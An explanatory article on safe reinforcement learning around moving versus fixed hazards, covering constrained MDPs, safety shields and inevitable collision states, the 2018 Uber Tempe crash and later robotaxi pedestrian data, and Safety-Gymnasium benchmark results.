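# Avoiding constraint violations around moving agents and around fixed hazards

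## How motion changes what counts as safe

In safe reinforcement learning, a machine learns to act by trial and error while staying within stated limits. A delivery robot has to reach the right door without hitting anyone, and a robot arm has to fill a box without hitting the table or the worker beside it. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar noted in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) that most methods for exploring safely assumed dangers that were known beforehand and stayed the same. But people, vehicles and other robots move, and some of them change course because of what the machine does. This affects what "safe" can mean, regardless of how well the machine learns.

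The agent is the machine whose behaviour has to be safe. Its policy is the rule, now usually a trained neural network, that turns the agent's observations into actions. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses "policy" interchangeably with the control engineer's term "feedback controller". A hazard is anything the agent must not touch or enter, and a constraint violation is an event, such as a collision, that breaks a stated limit. During training the agent receives a reward, a number that is high when the task goes well. A separate number, the cost, rises above zero at any step where a violation occurs.

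If safety is measured separately from reward, the designer need not decide in advance how many seconds of saved travel time a crash is worth. Using reward alone can encourage unsafe behavior. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, mention a self-driving car that earns a high reward by driving fast, which makes it more likely to hit something.

### A budget for violations

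The usual mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process. Eitan Altman set out its theory in 1999, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call it the prevalent formalism of recent years. It consists of states s, actions a, a reward r(s, a), a cost c(s, a), and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to fix those probabilities, with no need for the history. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later steps count for less. The problem is to find the policy that solves

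maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where the sums run over time steps t, E is the average over all the ways a run can go, and d is the budget for cost.

Training algorithms often enforce the cost budget d by giving cost a weight λ. The agent learns from the reward minus λ times the cost. The algorithm raises λ while the measured cost is above d and lowers it when the cost is below d.

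A policy can meet a limit on average collisions per run and still hit many people in a single run. Suppose each collision counts as 1 and the limit d is 0.1, ignoring the discount. A policy that collides once in every ten runs meets the limit, and so does one that has no collisions in ninety-nine runs and hits ten people in the hundredth.

The stricter alternative is a limit that holds at every step of every run. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a robot that may release a glass only over a stable surface. A good average over many glasses can still include some that were dropped. In theory, setting d to zero turns the average limit into the strict one, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if all of them are zero (except for events of zero probability). But a learning algorithm estimates the average from a finite number of runs, so it can't prove that the next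 run will be free of violations, even if every run so far has been.

When the limit has to hold also matters. Zhao and colleagues sort methods by whether they guarantee safety only once learning has settled or throughout learning. Agents that need to be safe only at the end can explore freely and learn efficiently, but they violate limits along the way. Keeping an agent safe throughout requires either a lot of prior knowledge about its surroundings or slow expansion from a policy already known to be safe, and the agent explores less as a result. Violations during training are harmless in a simulator but are real accidents on a factory floor.

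### Staying safe

An agent that is violating no constraint now may still be unable to avoid violating one later. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) describe a drone that has not hit anything but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state free of violation, from the safe set, which contains the states from which the agent can avoid every future violation, given one's assumptions about the hazard.

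Forward invariance makes it possible to prove that an agent will stay safe forever without checking every future step. A set of states S is forward invariant under a policy if every run that starts in S stays in S. If S also contains no violations, an agent that starts in S will always be safe. To prove that S is forward invariant, it is enough to show that the policy's action in each state in S leads to a state in S. Some safe set is usually easy to find, but the useful one is the maximal safe set, which contains every state from which some policy can stay safe forever.

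In *Inevitable collision states*, Fraichard and Asama (2004) gave that name to states from which an agent will eventually collide whatever it does. Formally, s is an inevitable collision state if, for every possible sequence of controls φ, an agent that starts from s and follows φ is in collision at some time t. The time and place of the collision may depend on φ. In *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle (2020) gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a large wall. The region from which the vehicle cannot avoid hitting the wall grows with the square of its speed.

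If the hazard's future motion is known, every state is either in the maximal safe set or an inevitable collision state. If the motion is uncertain, there are also states where the agent cannot guarantee an escape but may escape, depending on how the hazard moves. Worst-case methods forbid these states, while probabilistic methods allow them as long as the chance of a violation stays below a chosen limit.

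A shield, which much of the literature calls a safety filter, applies these ideas while the agent is running by checking each action the policy proposes and changing or replacing the unsafe ones. Hsu and colleagues show that a perfect shield exists in principle. It allows an action whenever the next state is certain to lie in the maximal safe set, and otherwise substitutes one that keeps the agent inside. But that set is hard to find. It can be computed in advance by working backwards from the violations, but according to Schoellig and colleagues the effort grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state. A barrier function, a formula whose value stays at or above zero inside a safe set, takes less computation but usually certifies a smaller set. A third option is to keep an escape ready instead of computing a set.

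In that last method, the policy proposes an action, and the shield simulates it for one step, followed by a fallback manoeuvre such as braking to a stop. If the fallback reaches a state known to be safe, with no violation on the way, the agent carries out the proposed action. Otherwise it carries out the fallback that passed the check one step earlier. As long as the simulation is accurate and the agent starts in a state with a safe fallback, it always has a tested fallback available.

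All of this depends on having a known safe state to end in. Around fixed hazards, a robot at rest and clear of every wall is in such a state because it can stay clear by not moving, though Hsu and colleagues remark that a robot that never moves may not satisfy its buyer.

### A robot, a wall and a cart

A robot travelling down a corridor at v = 2 m/s that can brake at a = 2 m/s² stops in v/a = 1 second and covers v²/2a = 1 metre while braking. If there is a wall ahead, the robot only needs to know how far away it is and start braking while that distance is still at least 1 metre.

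If the robot is facing a cart approaching at 1.5 m/s instead of a wall, it has to start braking when the cart is 2.5 metres away. In the second the robot needs to stop, it travels 1 metre and the cart travels 1.5. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) uses the same kind of sum, plus a buffer, for a simulated delivery robot. That robot checks whether it can change lanes before braking.

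When the cart is 2 metres away, the robot has a metre to spare if the cart is parked, but can no longer stop before they touch if the cart is approaching. A photograph of the corridor would look the same in both cases. A state made up of positions alone is therefore no longer Markov, because what happens next also depends on the hazard's velocity. The state has to include that velocity, which the agent usually has to estimate from several consecutive observations.

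Working robots have often ignored the motion of the people around them. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) reports that the collision avoidance of the museum guides Rhino, Minerva, Robox and Rackham treated a walking visitor as a stationary object. They still operated in crowds for long periods without noticeable collision problems. Fraichard conjectured that the visitors had avoided the robots, but he admitted that this was provocative and offered no measurements to support it. Still, the possibility is a reason to be careful about treating a lack of collisions as evidence that a robot is safe when the people around it can see it coming.

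The 2.5-metre gap ensures only that the robot is standing still when the cart arrives. Unless the cart turns or brakes, it then runs into the robot. To avoid a cart that does neither, the robot must brake to a standstill and then reverse until it is backing away as fast as the cart is approaching. Fraichard derives the gap needed for this as (v + v_b)²/2a, where v_b is the speed of the approaching object. Here that is 3.5²/4, or about 3.06 metres, and the manoeuvre takes 1.75 seconds. The robot must then keep reversing at 1.5 m/s for as long as the cart keeps coming, which requires an empty corridor behind it.

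In *Relaxing the Inevitable Collision State Concept*, Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2011) deliberately aim for a weaker guarantee, called passive motion safety, that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. If everything that moved followed the same rule, there would be no collisions. However, this definition counts a stationary robot as safe even while something is hitting it.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) measured how much is lost by relying on the brakes. They tested a simulated robot arm in three settings: a model space station and an asteroid circled the arm on fixed orbits, balls flew at it from random directions, or a person reached for random points without regard for the arm. One fallback was to brake, and the other was a policy trained beforehand to dodge, which the shield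 simulated either 0.5 or 2 seconds ahead. The arm's task policy chose its actions at random, which made for a harsh test of the fallback.

| Setting | No fallback | Braking | Dodging, 0.5 s ahead | Dodging, 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbiting objects | 2.6 s | 13.9 s | 170.4 s | over 2,000 s |
| Thrown balls | 3.3 s | 21.3 s | 64.1 s | 160.3 s |
| Person reaching | 3.4 s | 31.9 s | 62.9 s | 72.3 s |

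*Average time until a collision, from Kiemel and colleagues.*

With braking as the fallback, the arm no longer hit the table or itself, and every remaining collision was with a moving object. Dodging prevented more collisions than braking, partly because it looked further ahead than the roughly 0.3 seconds the arm needed to stop. But dodging already did much better with a lookahead of 0.5 seconds. Among the orbiting objects, the braking shield also overruled the policy more often than the dodging shield with a 2-second lookahead (9.7% of actions against 7.5%).

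The thrown balls are the hardest case when the arm only has to dodge. When Kiemel and colleagues ran the dodging policy without a task, it lasted more than 40,000 seconds on average in each of the other two settings, because it could move the arm to a spot that nothing else reached. There was no such spot among the balls, and the policy lasted 85 seconds on average.

### Old maps and growing regions

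An agent that learns from violations builds some form of map of where the dangers are. With fixed hazards, the map only gets better, because a place that was safe yesterday is still safe today. The agent can always retreat to where it has already been.

Wachi and colleagues studied how this reasoning changes when safety varies with time, using the example of a rover near the Moon's poles, where the light it needs for power and vision changes drastically. States that the rover had correctly marked as safe may stop being safe, and the region open to it can shrink until it has no acceptable move left. Retreating no longer guarantees safety either. The rover must be able to reach somewhere that will be safe at the next step, so the current safe set depends on the next one, which depends on the one after that. Wachi and colleagues avoid this endless dependence by assuming that safety cannot change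 faster than a known rate and using a cautious estimate of the next safe set. That assumption suits fading light, but they explicitly exclude dangers that appear suddenly between one step and the next, which would include a person stepping out of a doorway.

For such movers, often the only thing an agent can rely on is a top speed. Suppose the robot in the corridor enters an open hall and sees something that can move at 1.5 m/s at most. One second later, it may be anywhere within 1.5 metres of where it was, a disc of about 7 square metres. After three seconds, the radius is 4.5 metres and the area about 64 square metres. Engineers call this the reachable set, which is everywhere something could be at a given future time under stated limits on its motion. Bouraine and colleagues apply the same method to what the robot cannot see. They treat every point on the edge of its view as something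 that might be about to move, so the area the robot can count on being clear also shrinks inward from that edge.

If the disc keeps growing, it eventually covers the whole floor. No path then stays clear of it forever, so a test for inevitable collision states rejects every state. Looking less far ahead avoids this, but it brings back the older problem that an agent with a limited horizon may accept a state from which a collision is already inevitable. Fraichard notes that with fixed hazards, it is enough to look ahead for as long as the robot takes to stop. With moving hazards, a collision can lie arbitrarily far in the future. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, which presents a method for computing safe sets, states that safety forever is not possible in general when the surroundings change, but achieves it in two special cases.

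A longer look ahead does not always help in practice. In the thrown-ball setting, Kiemel and colleagues found that extending the simulation from 2 to 3 seconds cut the average time to a collision from 160 to 116 seconds. With the 3-second simulation, the shield was often simulating the next ball as well, using a guessed direction.

In a crowd, the discs of positions that each mover could reach overlap almost at once. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues observe in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that the set of possible inevitable collision states then grows so large that the robot has to stop and wait far too often. They instead estimate the probability of a collision and accept some risk. The alternative is to assume more about how the movers will behave, which makes the discs smaller.

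### Five kinds of hazard

How much an agent can assume about a moving object depends on how the object moves. *Methods for Collision-Free Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments* (2014) describes two extremes. If an object keeps a constant speed and direction, the agent only needs to work out where it will be, but if the object is pursuing the agent, the set of places it might be keeps growing over the period the agent plans for. One can sort hazards more finely by how their motion depends on the agent, and the cart can serve as an example of each kind.

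A parked cart is a fixed hazard. Old maps of it stay valid and stopping short of it is safe.

A cart on a factory rail moves the same way whatever the robot does, so the robot can predict the cart's motion first and then plan around the prediction. Past prediction errors remain informative for the same reason, even though the motion may be partly random, like that of a thrown ball.

A worker who is pushing the cart and can see the robot may react by slowing down, stepping aside, or speeding up to get past first. Prediction and planning then depend on each other, because where the cart goes depends on what the robot is about to do. The worker's willingness to give way can help the robot, which may find no acceptable path if it ignores this. But a robot that relies on it too heavily risks a collision when the worker is looking elsewhere.

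The cart may instead belong to a second robot that is still learning. This robot also reacts, but its reactions change from week to week as its policy changes, partly in response to the first robot's behaviour. Data from last week therefore describe a policy it no longer follows. Even if neither robot is badly designed, each has to learn while the other's behaviour keeps changing.

Finally, someone may be steering the cart with the aim of hitting the robot. Averages are much less useful here, because an opponent will look for situations that almost never arise by chance. The robot needs an action that works against every move the opponent could make. Sometimes one exists. For example, a robot that can move at 2 m/s can outrun a cart limited to 1.5 m/s if it has open floor and enough of a head start to turn around. On open floor, a faster and equally nimble pursuer will eventually catch the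 robot, however cautious it is.

A robot that measures only position and velocity cannot tell whether a cart 2.5 metres away and closing at 1.5 m/s is on a rail or being steered by a worker, a learning robot or an attacker. Hsu and colleagues suggest reading any safety guarantee as a statement of the conditions under which it holds, including how nearby movers behave. The 4.5-metre disc depends only on the assumed top speed being correct, while any smaller region also depends on the designer being right about what controls the cart.

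## The 2018 Tempe crash: a pedestrian whose path was mispredicted

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a multi-lane road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own automated driving system and put a human operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The system tracked her until the car hit her, but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed those seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

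### Changing labels and lost history

Uber's software sorted each object it detected into one of four classes (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other"). It then predicted the object's path from a goal typical of its class and from its tracking history, the places where the sensors had already detected it. For example, the software usually assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane.

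The software assigned no goal to objects it classed as "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk, as Herzberg was. It could still predict from their measured velocity that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using that object's tracking history. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical annex to the investigation, describes how this affected predictions of Herzberg's path.

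| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, a laser sensor) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
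| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

*How the system classified Herzberg and predicted her path, from the NTSB.*

For just over four seconds, none of these predictions placed her in the car's path, though she was walking steadily across it from left to right. The road's lanes were 13.6 feet (4.1 metres) wide, a distance a person covers in about three seconds at an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s.

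The predictions went wrong in two ways. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it was left with a single position, from which it could not determine how she was moving. When the classification stayed the same for a few tenths of a second, the software had some history to use again. But by then it was treating her as a vehicle or a bicycle, so it predicted that she would move along the lane instead of across it.

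At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified the object as stationary and only partly in the lane, so it planned to steer around it to the right, the direction Herzberg was walking. Three tenths of a second later, that plan no longer worked.

Better classification would have helped, but the software could have detected that she was moving sideways without knowing what she was, just by remembering a few of her positions. A worst-case method of the kind used later for lane changes would have considered everywhere she could have reached.

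### Why the car braked so late

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required the car to decelerate at more than 7 m/s², or to increase its deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In these cases, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and searched for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to step in during that second, but the system did not alert her when the delay began.

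When the second was up, the software was allowed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car had been travelling at almost 45 mph and had already started slowing for a planned right turn. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Removing the one-second delay would not have been enough without also changing the braking limits. At 5 m/s³, deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time left. If the car had started braking immediately within those limits, it would have lost only about 8 mph before reaching her.

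Braking harder might have worked even at that late stage. The Volvo's built-in emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber had it switched off whenever Uber's own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact, avoided her in 17 variations, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

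Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking at a constant speed in a straight line. But the safety-testing organisation Thatcham Research also ran a physical test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. In the 17 successful simulations, slowing down gave the pedestrian time to walk out of the car's way, so in this respect a moving hazard can be easier to avoid than a wall.

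After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed and to consider that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking even when this would only soften an impact, and raised the limit on the rate at which deceleration could increase to 20 m/s³. When Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a version from September 2018, the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. But Uber was testing its own software on a crash it already knew about, and the new version included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much keeping the history would have helped by itself.

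### The operator and the company

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

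The NTSB also concluded that Uber's self-driving division had contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to pay less attention to an automated system when it rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. It filmed the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and it had no safety division. The NTSB traced these failings to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

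Uber could have foreseen that someone would cross there. It trained its operators to deal with people crossing outside crosswalks, and they told investigators that they routinely encountered this. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. But the fleet's crash history gave little warning of this weakness. In 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car. The test car struck something in only two, once a bent post and once a parked car.

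The crash provides little evidence about whether a policy trained around fixed hazards can cope with moving ones. The NTSB traced the mistaken predictions to rules that Uber had designed for assigning goals and discarding history, and a human supervisor also failed to intervene. However, learned policies face the same problem if their observations leave out how objects have been moving.

### Pedestrian crash rates since Tempe

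Calculating how often driverless cars hit pedestrians requires both the number of crashes and the distance driven, but US companies have to report only the crashes, not their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, so it covers every company that files reports but can't estimate crash rates. Most published rates are for Waymo, a robotaxi company that releases its mileage voluntarily.

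*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, compared Waymo's crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human drivers' police-reported crashes in the same areas. Because companies report even trivial contact, the researchers read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. By that standard, Waymo had 64 crashes, and its crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers.

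Only one of the 64 involved a pedestrian. This gives a rate of 0.02 per million miles, about a quarter of the 0.08 for human drivers. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.03 to 1.69, so the data are compatible with anything from a 97% lower rate to a 69% higher one. The ratio also depends on judgements about severity. Across all the companies, the researchers excluded 33 of 39 pedestrian collisions as too minor, and counting even a few more for Waymo would have changed the ratio considerably.

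In its own analyses, Waymo counts crashes in which anyone reported an injury. It reports 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than the human benchmark over 56.7 million miles, in a study accepted by *Traffic Injury Prevention*. According to Quartz (2026), the reduction was 93% over more than 220 million miles through March 2026. Waymo's data have since grown to over 270 million miles and show 82% fewer injury crashes of all kinds.

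Empty robotaxis explain part of the overall reduction in injuries. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in their sample had nobody inside. Empty cars can't explain a drop in injuries to pedestrians. But the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and some people may behave differently around a car they recognise as driverless. Waymo's cars probably injure fewer pedestrians per mile than the average driver in the cities where they operate, although the precise figures come from the company. The figures don't cover other companies or roads where Waymo had not been driving.

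### A child behind stopped cars

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign. She crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV in front of it, into the path of the Waymo car, which was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h). She reported minor injuries.

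In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo states that its system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and braked to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The statement does not name the model, but Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data*, describe one that Waymo uses for such comparisons, based on drivers who were already looking at the danger. They note that real drivers cannot stay that attentive, which makes the model a demanding standard for reacting to a hazard.

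The comparison begins with the car already in that situation, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is also investigating how it got there. NHTSA opened the investigation five days after the collision. According to its *ODI Resume* (2026), NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The investigation also covers how the system is meant to behave around schools, including whether it keeps to speed limits. As of March 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

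The system in Tempe had more than five seconds of observations but used them poorly. In Santa Monica, the system had no observations of the child until she came out from behind the SUV, so a perfect memory of past positions would not have helped. Before then, the only protection was to drive slowly enough to stop for someone who might be hidden there, a precaution that Bouraine and colleagues build into their method.

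A slightly lower speed could have mattered. Braking that slows a car from 17 mph to 6 mph would stop one travelling at about 16 mph (the square root of 17² − 6²) in the same distance. This estimate is rough because Waymo's speeds are approximate and a slower car would have reached the child at a different moment. The speed limit at the collision site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

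## Safety-Gymnasium: learning around fixed zones and circling objects

Records of real crashes contain too few collisions with pedestrians to show how well a learned policy copes with movement. In a simulator, researchers can train a policy from scratch, let it hit things thousands of times and count every violation. Safety-Gymnasium, a free collection of simulated tasks, includes both fixed and moving hazards. Policies generally do worse on its basic task with moving hazards than on the one without them. But the two tasks differ in several other ways, and policies do similarly badly on a harder task with no moving hazards.

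Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) released OpenAI's Safety Gym with *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* because researchers were testing their methods on different tasks, which made the results hard to compare. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt it on physics software that still received updates and added robots, tasks and a library of 16 training algorithms.

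### Robots, zones and gremlins

The simplest robot, Point, moves around a flat floor with one control for turning and one for going forwards or backwards. Car has two separately driven wheels, so it must coordinate them even to drive straight. Doggo has four legs, each with three controls. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps and starts with a new random layout, so a policy can't succeed by memorising a route.

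In a Goal task, the robot drives to a marked circle, and a new circle appears elsewhere when it arrives. In a Button task, the robot has to touch whichever of four buttons is lit, and the simulator then picks the next one at random. Both tasks reward progress towards the target and give a bonus for reaching it.

The fixed hazards include flat circular zones, which the robot can drive through but which incur a cost of 1 for each step it is inside. Pillars are solid and immovable, and touching one also incurs a cost, but the standard tasks include them only when the robot has to push a box. Vases are light blocks that move only if the robot knocks them.

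Gremlins are small boxes that move by themselves, and touching one adds to the robot's cost signal. Under the default settings in Safety Gym's *engine.py*, each one moves in a circle with a radius of 0.3 metres. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* documentation page, moving objects follow a set pattern, although a physical push can disturb it. A gremlin therefore doesn't dodge or chase the robot.

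Gremlins are also an unusually mild kind of moving hazard. With the default settings, a gremlin's body stays within about 0.44 metres of the centre of its circle unless something pushes it. A robot that knew where the centres were could treat each gremlin as a fixed zone of that radius, without predicting its motion. This zone doesn't grow over time, unlike the region a walking person could reach.

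### Sensing distance but not velocity

The robot doesn't receive the positions of those centres. It detects objects through a simulated range sensor that divides its surroundings into 16 sectors of 22.5 degrees. Each reading is based on the distance to the nearest object of one kind in a sector, up to 3 metres away. Safety-Gymnasium's *Button* page lists four sets of these readings, for buttons, the current target, gremlins and hazard zones. Other sensors measure the robot's own motion, but none measures a gremlin's velocity.

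The robot can only work out that velocity by comparing successive readings. If the nearest gremlin is 1.00 metre away and, a tenth of a second later, 0.95 metres away, the gap is closing at 0.5 m/s. If the robot is moving towards the gremlin at 0.3 m/s, the gremlin must be moving towards the robot at 0.2 m/s.

Sideways movement is harder to detect because it barely changes the distance. It shows up mainly as a shift between sectors, which are each about 0.4 metres wide at a distance of one metre. The distance readings can also be misleading, because a reading drops suddenly when a second, closer gremlin enters the sector, even though neither gremlin has moved quickly.

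These comparisons require memory. Ray et al. and Ji et al. both used feedforward networks, whose output depends only on the current observation. Such a policy can learn to stay far from gremlins in general, but it can't treat an approaching gremlin differently from a retreating one at the same distance. Unlike Uber's software in Tempe, which discarded an object's history, these networks never receive one. Researchers could fix this by giving the network its last few observations, or by using a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

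### Putting a price on cost

Many of the algorithms that Ji and colleagues tested use Lagrangian learning, in which the weight λ acts as a price on cost. Training repeats a cycle. The robot first runs a batch of episodes with its current policy (about 20 in these experiments), and the algorithm averages their total cost. It then updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − limit))

Here η sets how fast λ changes, and the maximum keeps λ from becoming negative, because a negative λ would reward violations. The algorithm also adjusts the policy, making an action more likely if the resulting reward, minus λ times the cost, was higher than expected.

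For example, suppose the cost limit is the usual 25 per episode, the Lagrange multiplier starts at 0, and η = 0.01. Suppose also that a shortcut through a hazard zone earns 2 extra units of reward but takes 4 steps inside the zone, which adds a cost of 4.

| Update | Measured cost | New price λ | Net value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 0 + 0.01 × 40 = 0.40 | 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.40 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.60 | 2 − 2.4 = −0.4 |
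| 3 | 20 | 0.60 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.55 | 2 − 2.2 = −0.2 |

*An invented example of three price updates.*

The shortcut is still worth taking after the first update but not after the second, so the policy learns to go around the zone and the cost falls to 20. The penalty weight then starts to fall too. If the cost stays at 20, two more updates lower the weight to 0.45, and the shortcut becomes worthwhile again.

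This is one reason cost tends to swing above and below the limit during training. Ji and colleagues saw larger swings with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on cost to the standard algorithm PPO, than with a method that doesn't update a penalty as it trains. A variant called CPPO-PID also accounts for how fast the cost is changing, and spent less time far above the limit.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, does not keep a running penalty weight on cost. At each update, it considers only policies close to the current one and looks for the one with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. If none meets the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that cuts cost as much as possible and ignores reward.

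CPO's predictions are approximate, and in 2019 Ray and colleagues found that CPO did not fully meet the cost limit on nearly all the Safety Gym tasks. The Lagrangian methods mostly met the limit but earned far less reward. Averaged over 18 tasks, PPO-Lagrangian earned 24% of the reward of ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, while CPO earned 78%.

### Results on Goal and Button tasks

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) has the newest results here, but its main comparison includes Goal tasks and no Button tasks. To compare the two kinds of task, the table uses 2023 results from Ji and colleagues, showing five of the nine algorithms they tested on single robots. TRPO-Lagrangian adds a penalty for constraint violations to TRPO, a standard algorithm that, like PPO, limits how much the policy changes in one update.

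| Algorithm | Point, Goal 1 | Point, Button 1 | Car, Goal 1 | Car, Goal 2 | Car, Button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (ignores cost) | 26.3 / 48.2 | 26.1 / 151.4 | 32.6 / 58.9 | 31.6 / 215.7 | 15.7 / 398.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12.5 / 37.6 | 5.8 / 33.0 | 14.6 / 9.8 | 0.6 / 16.8 | 0.1 / 11.9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 19.0 / 22.9 | 7.1 / 32.3 | 27.5 / 27.3 | 3.3 / 47.2 | −0.7 / 26.9 |
| CPPO-PID | 8.2 / 26.3 | −0.1 / 20.9 | 1.0 / 61.7 | 0.1 / 23.1 | −1.7 / 10.0 |
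| CPO | 20.5 / 27.4 | 3.2 / 40.2 | 26.2 / 40.7 | 3.6 / 32.6 | 1.3 / 43.7 |

*Older results (2023): average reward / average cost per episode, with a cost limit of 25, from Ji and colleagues. The number after each task is its difficulty level.*

With the Point robot, PPO earns almost the same reward on Goal 1 and Button 1. The tasks differ much more when an algorithm has to limit cost. TRPO-Lagrangian keeps 72% of PPO's reward on Goal 1 but only 27% on Button 1. Of the eight algorithms that try to limit cost, four meet the limit on Goal 1, but only CPPO-PID meets it on Button 1, and its reward there is slightly negative.

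The drop in reward also appeared when Ji and colleagues ran TRPO-Lagrangian from two other code libraries. In both, the algorithm kept a smaller share of PPO's reward on Button 1 than on Goal 1. But the exact scores depend heavily on the library. CPO's cost on Button 1 ranged from 1.6 to 3.3 times the limit across the three libraries.

### Whether motion explains the gap

Button 1 differs from Goal 1 in more than the addition of gremlins. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page lists eight hazard zones for Goal 1, plus one vase that the robot can hit without cost. Button 1 has four hazard zones and four gremlins, and at any moment three of its four buttons are wrong and incur a cost if the robot touches them. A button can therefore change from target to hazard without moving. The robot also has to touch a small button, whereas in a Goal task it only has to enter a circle, which has three times the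 button's radius at Safety Gym's default sizes.

Goal 2 is a useful check because it has no gremlins. It has ten hazard zones and ten vases, and hitting a vase now incurs a cost. With the Point robot, PPO had an average reward of 26.4 and a cost of 159.3 on Goal 2, very close to its results on Button 1. TRPO-Lagrangian's reward was 4.2 on Goal 2 and 7.1 on Button 1. The Car robot also did poorly on Goal 2. Adding many stationary objects can therefore reduce reward as much as switching from Goal 1 to Button 1 does.

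Using the same cost limit of 25 for every task also makes some tasks harder than others. To meet it, the Point robot has to cut PPO's cost by 48% on Goal 1 and by 83% on Button 1. Some of the reward lost on Button 1 may reflect this larger reduction.

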